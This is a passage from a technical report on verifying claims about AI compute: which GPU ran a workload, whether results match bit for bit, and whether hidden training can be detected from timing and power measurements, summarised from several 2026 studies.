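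The emulator doesn't yet model every kernel that PyTorch can run. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, a closed library that sometimes chooses a proprietary kernel Cankaya hasn't modelled. When it did so on an H100 with a 100-token input, 37.9% of the results of one multiplication differed. The problem disappeared at 250 tokens and above. The emulator also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the most capable models, though Cankaya expects that adding them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

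Emulation is slow, but a verifier can check a small sample without time pressure. Cankaya considers a provider whose model uses 100 billion parameters per token. If the verifier checks 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day, she has a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. He estimates that the arithmetic alone would occupy about three large server CPUs, and that emulation would multiply that by at least ten. With much longer texts and ten times the sample, the same adjustment for emulation gives about 2,750 CPUs. He doesn't report how long the emulator actually takes.

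A provider could also use an emulator to run the customer's query on other hardware and, in principle, produce the exact bits an H100 would. An exact match is therefore strong evidence of the weights and the computation, but it is evidence of the GPU only if emulation is too slow or too expensive for the provider.

### Identifying the GPU from the text

A customer with no trace can still look for signs of rounding errors in the text she receives. Wimbauer and colleagues needed only the text of the answers. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier method that distinguished between GPUs with 83.9% to 100% accuracy, but only with access to the model.

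The researchers set up 30 systems, combining different serving programs and attention software with an H100, an A100 or an L4. They sent prompts for which a tiny numerical difference could change the answer. Some were yes-or-no questions, and others required the model to repeat an unusual string of characters or find a number in a long text. A classifier then had to identify the GPU from the answers. The table shows its accuracy at different temperatures. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

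| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 70% | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 98% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 65% | 49% | 57% |
| Average | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature zero, 113 well-chosen prompts were enough for a classifier to identify the GPU and the software perfectly. But the classifier was trained on the same 30 systems it was tested on, so the result shows that these systems leave distinct, repeatable patterns, not that the method would work on a system with new software. With a batch size that wasn't in the training data, its accuracy for the GPU fell to 97%, 85% and 68% on the three models.

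Above temperature zero, the customer would learn fairly little even from up to 50 answers to each prompt. If the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong GPUs, a verdict of "H100" multiplies the odds of an H100 over an A100 by about 7 at a temperature of 0.3 and by about 3 at 0.9. If the customer trains the classifier at one temperature and the provider uses another, accuracy drops to between 34% and 42%, hardly better than guessing.

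The method also assumes she knows the model and its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) and can build a copy of each candidate system. She can do that for an open model, but not for the private systems of the largest AI companies. The three GPUs have different chip designs, so the results don't show whether she could tell an H100 from an H200. If those two produce identical bits, no prompt will distinguish them. A dishonest provider could also add enough noise to hide the pattern, or recognise and divert these prompts as easily as unusual timing queries.

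This is still an easy way to test a careless provider's claim about its hardware class. A customer who pays for H100s but suspects that some of her queries go to A100s could run the test without the provider's help if the service lets her set the temperature to zero.

### Exact values against a deadline

A verifier who checks both timing and exact values might be able to rule out two kinds of cheating. A provider that does less work can wait to match the expected time, but its values will be wrong. A provider that uses an emulator can match the exact values, but the emulator is slow. This is an inference from separate results, and it depends on how slow emulation is.

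In the earlier challenge, the provider has 100 ms, by a clock the verifier trusts, to commit to its intermediate results for a new prompt of 4,096 tokens. This time, the verifier recomputes a sample of those results on her own H100 or with an emulator, and accepts them only if every bit matches.

An H100 SXM needs at least 66 ms for this prompt. The server CPU in Cankaya's estimate could do the same arithmetic in about 4 seconds. If emulation makes it ten times slower, it would need 40 seconds, which is 400 times the limit of a tenth of a second. The provider could divide the work among hundreds of CPUs, but they would have to exchange results at every layer and still meet that limit.

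An A100 would be a more realistic choice. Its tensor cores round differently, so it would probably have to do much of the emulation on its general-purpose cores. Badash and colleagues say tensor cores are at least ten times as fast for some calculations, so the A100's minimum of 210 ms would then rise to about 2 seconds, plus the time for the extra steps that emulation needs. A cleverer method might be faster, so someone should measure the emulation time before a verifier relies on it.

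The argument is much weaker when the model generates one token at a time. A token takes only 16 billion operations, which an emulator on one CPU might finish in about 10 ms, compared with the H100's floor of 4.8 ms. A few CPUs or a fast undeclared GPU might be as fast as the H100. The verifier should therefore use long prompts. These also suit exact checks because, in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped mattering for prompts of this length and the H100's proprietary kernels no longer caused mismatches.

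The table shows which checks should expose a deceptive provider that claims to use one H100 SXM. As in the earlier table of substitutions, the entries are inferred from how the checks work, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| What really ran | Deadline only | Values within a tolerance | Exact values only | Exact values by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-bit copy, on an H100 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
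| A fine-tune of the same shape, on an H100 | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| The declared model, on four A100s | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The declared model, on a newer chip design | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| An emulated H100, on other hardware | Probably | No | No | Probably |
| The declared model, on an H100 PCIe | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |
| The declared model, on an H200 | No | No | No | No |

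The second and third rows show the main gain over timing alone, which could not detect a fine-tune or a group of older cards. In the sixth row, the H100 PCIe probably has the same signature as the SXM, but its memory is slower. A test of generation speed would separate them, since the PCIe card needs at least 8 ms per token. The H200 passes every check because it uses the same chip design with more memory and can wait if it finishes early.

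Checking exact values would settle most of the doubt the customer still had after the timing check. Suppose an honest provider matches 90% of the time, because it sometimes fails to record a software update, and her rival explanations would produce a match 1% of the time (both figures are invented). A match then raises her confidence from 70% to 99.5%, compared with 82% from timing alone. A mismatch lowers it to 19%, so she should ask about updates and faulty memory before accusing anyone. She can do this only if she has the weights or someone she trusts does the check for her.

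Monfared and colleagues come close to this combination. They expect their matrix test to distinguish tensor cores from slower emulation on general-purpose cores by combining the response time with the correctness of the product. The test checks whether the product is correct, which an A100 could also achieve, but not whether its last bits match those from an H100. Their proposal to mix a rounding signature into the memory test would add a check similar to the missing one. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) applies the same principle to individual chips. Its design requires that nobody can produce a chip's fingerprint within the expected time without access to that chip, but this is a requirement rather than a measured result.

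Emulation may not be the provider's best option. Hardware that could imitate an H100 at full speed would probably cost far more than an H100, so it would be cheaper to keep a real one to answer the verifier's prompts, as with any timed challenge.

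## Which card ran the work, and whether it ran anything else

A provider that keeps one real H100 for the verifier's prompts can pass all the checks described so far and still serve its customers on something else. To rule this out, the verifier has to establish that one particular card did the work (the card claim) and that nothing else ran on it in the meantime (the exclusivity claim). A profile of a GPU class can't establish either claim, because all H100s of one product have the same floors and should produce the same bits, and a trace lists only the work the provider chose to include.

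Attestation can identify a card by the unique key in its chip. If attestation is unavailable or the verifier doesn't trust it, she needs a physical difference that distinguishes one H100 from another.

### Delays inside the chip

A GPU's processors lie at different distances from the memory they share, so the same read takes longer from some processors than from others. In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay published a probe that measures these delays. It is an ordinary GPU program that needs no special access to the machine:

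1. The probe starts one small task on each processor.
2. The tasks take turns, so that only one of them is reading memory at a time.
3. Each task makes a chain of reads, in which one read has to finish before the next can begin, and counts the clock cycles per read.
4. The probe repeats this for many addresses, which gives a table of delays from each processor to each region of memory.

This table is called a latency map. Alpay and Alpay recorded 358 maps over six hours on an RTX 5090 at full load. A processor's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every map correlated with the first at more than 0.9997. The map is therefore stable enough to identify a card, at least over that period.

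It also has to differ between cards. Alpay and Alpay report that a classifier told two cards apart with 100% accuracy, but the cards were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 processors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. A verifier could distinguish them by counting processors. The classifier's task was harder, because it used only the pattern of each processor's delays. Still, the result is little evidence that the classifier could distinguish two cards of the same product, and the paper leaves that question to earlier work.

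*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports the more useful test, on two L40 data-centre cards. The average delays were 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, too close to help much in telling the cards apart. But the difference between matching processors had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, while repeated measurements of one processor varied by less than 0.01 cycles. The two cards' maps of delay by processor had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier separated the cards every time, even after the researchers removed the difference in averages. They think the pattern comes from manufacturing variation and from which processors are switched off, since the chip has 144 and the L40 uses 142.

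Two cards can show that cards of the same product can differ, but a provider may own thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair of cards in 10,000 had maps too similar to tell apart. Two cards picked at random would almost always look different, but in a data centre with 10,000 cards, each card would be indistinguishable from about one other on average.

Neither paper maps an H100. Alpay and Başaran cite earlier measurements in which every processor of an H100 had about the same average delay, and delays differed only for particular pairs of processor and memory region. Identifying an individual H100 would therefore require the full table of delays, which might be less distinctive than an L40's.

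The verifier should also record the map under the conditions in which she will check it. After an hour at full load, the average delay of the L40's processors had drifted by at most 0.08 cycles, but the finer details of the map had changed. A classifier that identified individual processors with 99.2% accuracy on an idle L40 was only 8.5% accurate on a busy one. Training it on a busy card raised its accuracy to 91.4%.

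### Class and location from the same probe

A second version of the probe bypasses the caches and reads 64 addresses spread across the card's main memory. The delays show how the chip groups its processors. Alpay and Alpay tested one card of each product.

| Card | Processors | Groups | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 cycles |
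| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 cycles |

The B200 consists of two chips in one package, and a read that crosses between them takes 15.5 nanoseconds longer. This is good evidence of the chip generation, and it doesn't depend on which model the provider runs. But it is too coarse to detect some of the substitutions that matter here. An H100 SXM has the same chip design and number of processors as an H200, so it probably shows the same two groups. The A100 also has a divided cache, according to measurements that Alpay and Başaran cite, but its 108 processors would distinguish it.

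Alpay and Alpay also tested where the card was. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a machine that replies within a given time can be no further away than

distance = ½ × round-trip time × speed in fibre.

A reply in 0.79 milliseconds, for example, puts the machine within 79 kilometres. For the B200, they used 169 devices of RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet. They discarded one device because it reported an impossibly short time for its registered location. Measurements from the other 168 placed the card within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. They placed a V100, which had fewer devices nearby, within 270 kilometres of its declared site. An earlier test, which measured delays from a machine in Sofia to public landmarks, was much less precise and could not rule out Reykjavik.

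A provider can add a delay here too, so only a fast reply is informative, because it shows that something nearby answered. But a nearby machine could pass the question to a GPU in another country. Alpay and Alpay argue that the latency map prevents this, because the other GPU would have a different map. However, the verifier gets the map as data from the host, so she needs some assurance that the host measured it on the spot. They acknowledge that a provider with physical control can defeat or refuse the test, and offer the certificate "for cooperative hosts".

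### From the probe to the customer's answer

Alpay and Alpay combine their results in a certificate that contains hashes of the probe's code, its settings, the delay statistics and the network evidence, but nothing about the customer's query. The provider could add the root of her trace, but that would show only that it held both records when it made the certificate. The card with the right map might have run only the probe.

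Linking the probed card to the job is easiest for someone who rents a whole GPU and runs her own code. She can call the probe from inside her job, at moments the provider can't predict. To move her job to another card between two calls, the provider would have to copy the model's 16 GB of weights, which takes at least a quarter of a second at 64 GB/s. Calling the probe more often makes such a move harder to hide. But one full map of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, while an H100 could generate the whole 300-token answer in 1.4 seconds, so mapping the card around every answer would severely slow her work.

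An API customer can't run anything on the provider's card, so she would receive a map the provider measured. That is no better than receiving times the provider measured.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes registering each chip's fingerprint before sale and having trusted servers request it again at intervals, with a time limit on the reply. This would give the verifier a reference that the provider had no chance to alter, but the reply would identify only the card that answered the server. Monfared and colleagues connect the fingerprint more closely with the work by tying it to the record of the measurement and to the model used in the challenge, but their fingerprint identifies only a GPU class. A design that tied the map of a single card to the values in a trace might show which card ran the work, but none of these papers tests one. For now, an attested machine with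 an encrypted session to its GPU links the card to the work more directly.

### Eighteen minutes in an hour

Even if the verifier knew which card did the work, it would not know what else the card did. Suppose a provider declares that an H100 SXM spent an hour generating text with the 8-billion-parameter model, one token at a time, and the trace lists 458,000 passes. The verifier has timed such passes on known cards at 5.5 ms each, so the declared work accounts for 42 minutes, or 70% of the hour. That leaves up to 18 minutes unexplained, in which the card, at peak speed, could process about 67 million prompt tokens with the same model.

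The card may have been idle. The provider can also hide the gap by recording 7.86 ms for each pass, so that the same 458,000 passes fill the hour.

| Time counted for each pass | Declared work explains | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 ms, the floor | 36.6 minutes | 23.4 minutes |
| 5.5 ms, calibrated on known cards | 42 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 7.86 ms, recorded by the provider | 60 minutes | None |

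An inspector should therefore never subtract the recorded durations from the hour and treat the remainder as the provider's free time. Subtracting the floor is safest, because the provider can't pad it. But this counts every inefficiency as time available for undeclared work, so even a provider with good software appears to have time to spare. The calibrated time is a better estimate of what an honest provider needs, if the calibration is sound.

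She can also compare the recorded times with the calibrated band. Padding of 43% should stand out in generation, which is limited by memory and varies little between cards. Smaller padding is harder to detect. If the band extends 5% above the usual time, the provider can pad every pass by 5% and keep 4.8% of each card's time for other work. Across 10,000 cards, that equals 476 cards running full time.

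If two programs share a card, a declared pass may take 7.86 ms because the card spent part of that time running the other program. Even if the clock is trustworthy, the inspector can't tell from the duration whether the provider's software was slow or the card was also running something else.

The budget also assumes that declared work occupies the whole card while it runs. But generating one token at a time uses under 1% of the H100's arithmetic capacity, so an undeclared job that needed a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic could in principle run at the same time. The unexplained time may therefore understate how much undeclared work the card could do. How much two such jobs can overlap in practice would have to be measured, but a budget for arithmetic, alongside the one for time, would at least set an upper limit.

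### What a power meter adds

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive such a limit. Let h be the share of a card's peak arithmetic capacity that the declared work needs. That work takes at least a fraction h of the observation period, so

hidden work ≤ (1 − h) × γ,

where the unit is everything the card could do in the period at the declared number format, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's format relative to that one. On an A100, 8-bit integer arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit, so γ can be 2. If the declared work needs 70% of the card's capacity, the hidden work can be at most 0.3 in the same format, or 0.6 in the faster one.

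They then asked how far a power meter could lower this limit. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable should reveal extra work, but the energy per operation varies. Even within one 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules on the A100 they measured. An inspector who sees only the total can't tell a modest number of high-energy operations from a larger number of low-energy ones.

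| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most hidden work possible |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two transformer blocks the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| That the card draws the idle power of a warm card | 0.059 |

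The rows are cumulative, and each figure is for the level of declared work that leaves the most room for hidden work. The first figure exceeds 1 because of the faster format. It is an upper bound, and the most that Kimpson and colleagues hid in an experiment was 0.41. The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, which no deployed method can establish from outside the card. If the clock speed is unknown, the bound stays at about 1. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about the hidden work that an inspector would have to justify.

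With declared work at 70% of capacity, the energy meter alone doesn't lower the limit on hidden work, because the energy reading would allow about 1.75 and the card has room for only 0.6. Rerunning the declared work at a known clock speed would lower the limit to about 0.33. These figures follow from the paper's formulas and its measurements of A100s. The formulas also assume that the declared work really ran, which an inspector would still need to justify with the checks on committed values.

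### Recognising training

A total energy figure leaves out most of the information in a power reading. Two other teams looked at how the power signal changes over time to see whether the card was training a model, which many proposed agreements would restrict.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine values from the card's own counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory in use and clock speed. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU products, from a laptop card to the B200, and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time. Training's energy use is distinctive, at roughly three times as much per token as inference. This is because, after each prediction, the model has to work backwards through its layers to calculate how to adjust its weights, and this backward pass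 takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

The classifier also worked on GPU products missing from its training data. It was at least 99% accurate on a ninth product when trained on the other eight, but its accuracy on data-centre cards often fell below 50% when it was trained on only one consumer card. This suggests that a verifier needs variety in her calibration cards more than an exact match, at least for a question this broad.

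The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. If that rate applied evenly to every 30-second period, each card would cause nearly four false alarms an hour, far too many for inspectors to follow up in a large data centre. A higher threshold would reduce the number, but Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to prefer a lower one, accepting more false alarms to miss less training. They think a cloud provider is more likely to raise the threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

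They also disguised training runs in various ways and tested the classifier on them. It recognised 95.2% of these runs on average when the type of disguise was new to it, and 43% to 87% when the disguise was designed with knowledge of the classifier. All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the counters. Ensuring this in the provider's own data centre would require protected counters, signed readings and monitoring software that the provider can't replace.

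In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used changes in a GPU's current instead of the counters. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses these changes, around the power cables of one H200 NVL. The inspector would own the coil, so the provider could change the signal only by changing what the GPU does. The researchers recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computation with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current while the GPU updated the model's weights.

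The researchers made another 680 recordings of training disguised in one of four ways. When tested on a type of disguise it had not seen before, the classifier caught at least 99% of the runs for each of three types. The fourth type mixes inference with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of these runs, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the weight update. For the four models whose slowdowns they list, the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full training, which a determined provider might accept.

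Recognising training covers only part of the exclusivity claim. If a provider served a second, undeclared model on the same card, neither classifier would have a basis for flagging it, because serving a model is inference rather than training.

### A detector fitted only to declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asks whether the current looks like the work the provider declared, which is much closer to comparing a trace with a profile. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 NVL with the same kind of coil. The declared work was generating tokens, processing prompts and sitting idle.

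The detector divides the recording into five-second windows and gives each a score for how unlike the declared work it is. Two sets of recordings form its *reference*:

- The fit teaches it what the declared work looks like.
- The threshold set consists of separate recordings of declared work, and the detector's threshold is the score that 5% of their windows exceed.

The detector is built without any examples of training. When it runs continuously, it starts a new window every second and raises an alarm if three of the last five windows are above the threshold.

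On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training, between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long, among declared inference. The detector found all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Most of those hours were idle, and less than half an hour was token generation. The detector raised no false alarms during token generation, but the true rate for that work could still be as high as about six an hour.

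The detector was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during work unrelated to AI. This is the right response for the exclusivity claim, because that work was undeclared too. An alarm doesn't show what the work was. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which inspectors ask about before they accuse anyone.

His declarations name only broad kinds of work, while an execution trace gives the time of every pass. Passes of 5.5 ms repeat about 180 times per second, which is well within the coil's range. An inspector could therefore check whether the passes in the trace line up with the current she recorded and timed with her own clock. A match would support Premise 2, that the times in the trace are true, and any activity between the declared passes would be visible. None of these three studies tests this, and heavily batched or overlapping work might make the rhythm harder to detect.

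### References that hide training

The reference has to come from the provider's own card, so the provider may be able to influence it. Kimpson deliberately spoiled the reference in several ways and found that the check can fail loudly, raising alarms during declared work that alert the verifier to a problem, or silently, missing hidden training without raising any alarms.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
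|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes found | One alarm, while idle | None |
| Token generation only, in both sets | Flagged, but the alarm was usually already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Token generation in the fit, with idle added to the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Complete, with 18 windows of training in the threshold set | None of one shared run flagged | Flagged less often than before | Silent |
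| Complete, with 50 windows of training in the fit | None of one full training run flagged | Flagged less often than before | Silent |

The third row could happen through an honest mistake. The detector was not fitted on data from an idle card, so it gives idle windows high scores. When those windows are in the threshold set, they raise the threshold, because everything in that set is assumed to be acceptable work. A training workload scores lower than an idle card under this fit, so it passes.

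In the fourth row's run, training and declared inference shared the card as two separate programs. With a clean reference, the detector flagged every window of the run. Kimpson then added 18 windows (90 seconds) of ordinary training to the 340 windows (about half an hour) in the threshold set, and detection of the shared run fell to zero. The 5% rule explains why 18 windows were enough. Once training makes up about 5% of the threshold set, the threshold lies among the training scores.

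No alarm would warn the verifier, because a higher threshold makes declared work less likely to trigger one. As a precaution, the verifier could run known training and see whether the detector flags it. This test exposes the mistake in the third row, where the detector flagged only 0.17% of known training. It doesn't expose the 18 added windows, because the detector still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training, which scored further above the threshold than the shared run did.

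With 50 training windows in the fit, or 7% of it, the detector missed all of a full training run but still flagged all of a LoRA run. Hiding the shared run took a fit that was 60% training.

Undeclared work during calibration can also raise any limit in a timing profile that is set from a percentile. If a verifier sets a limit at the 99th percentile of 1,000 timings, about ten of them lie above it, so undeclared work during eleven of the runs could raise the limit to one of the slowed times. Honest traces would then pass more easily, and the verifier might take the lack of false alarms as a sign of a good profile. Bad recordings don't affect the floor, but the floor can't catch passes that undeclared work has slowed.

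Kimpson's main advice is that the verifier should witness the recordings and make sure nothing else can run during them. He compares the problem to warhead verification, in which inspectors compare weapons with a template and the hard part is showing the template is genuine. Recordings should also span several days, because a short reference from a single run of token generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

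The test runs should resemble the cheating that the verifier most wants to catch. For a timing profile, she could run the declared model with a small, known extra load on the card and see whether the check flags the run. If it flags a 20% slowdown but not a 5% one, she knows roughly how much undeclared work could go undetected.

All of Kimpson's results come from one GPU running a model with 168 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the customer's model. The disguised runs did not adapt to the detector, and the corrupted references used ordinary training, whereas a determined provider would choose its material carefully. The shared run's lowest score, 0.658, was only slightly above the threshold of 0.629, and some resamplings of the calibration runs raised the threshold to 0.641. A provider that serves dozens of models under changing demand would need a much larger and more varied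 reference, which undeclared jobs could more easily resemble.

A data centre also contains many cards that share power supplies. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies that case with a detector that tracks the regular rhythm of training in a whole site's power draw. Kimpson reports that it finds training hidden among declared inference, but so far only in simulated power traces.
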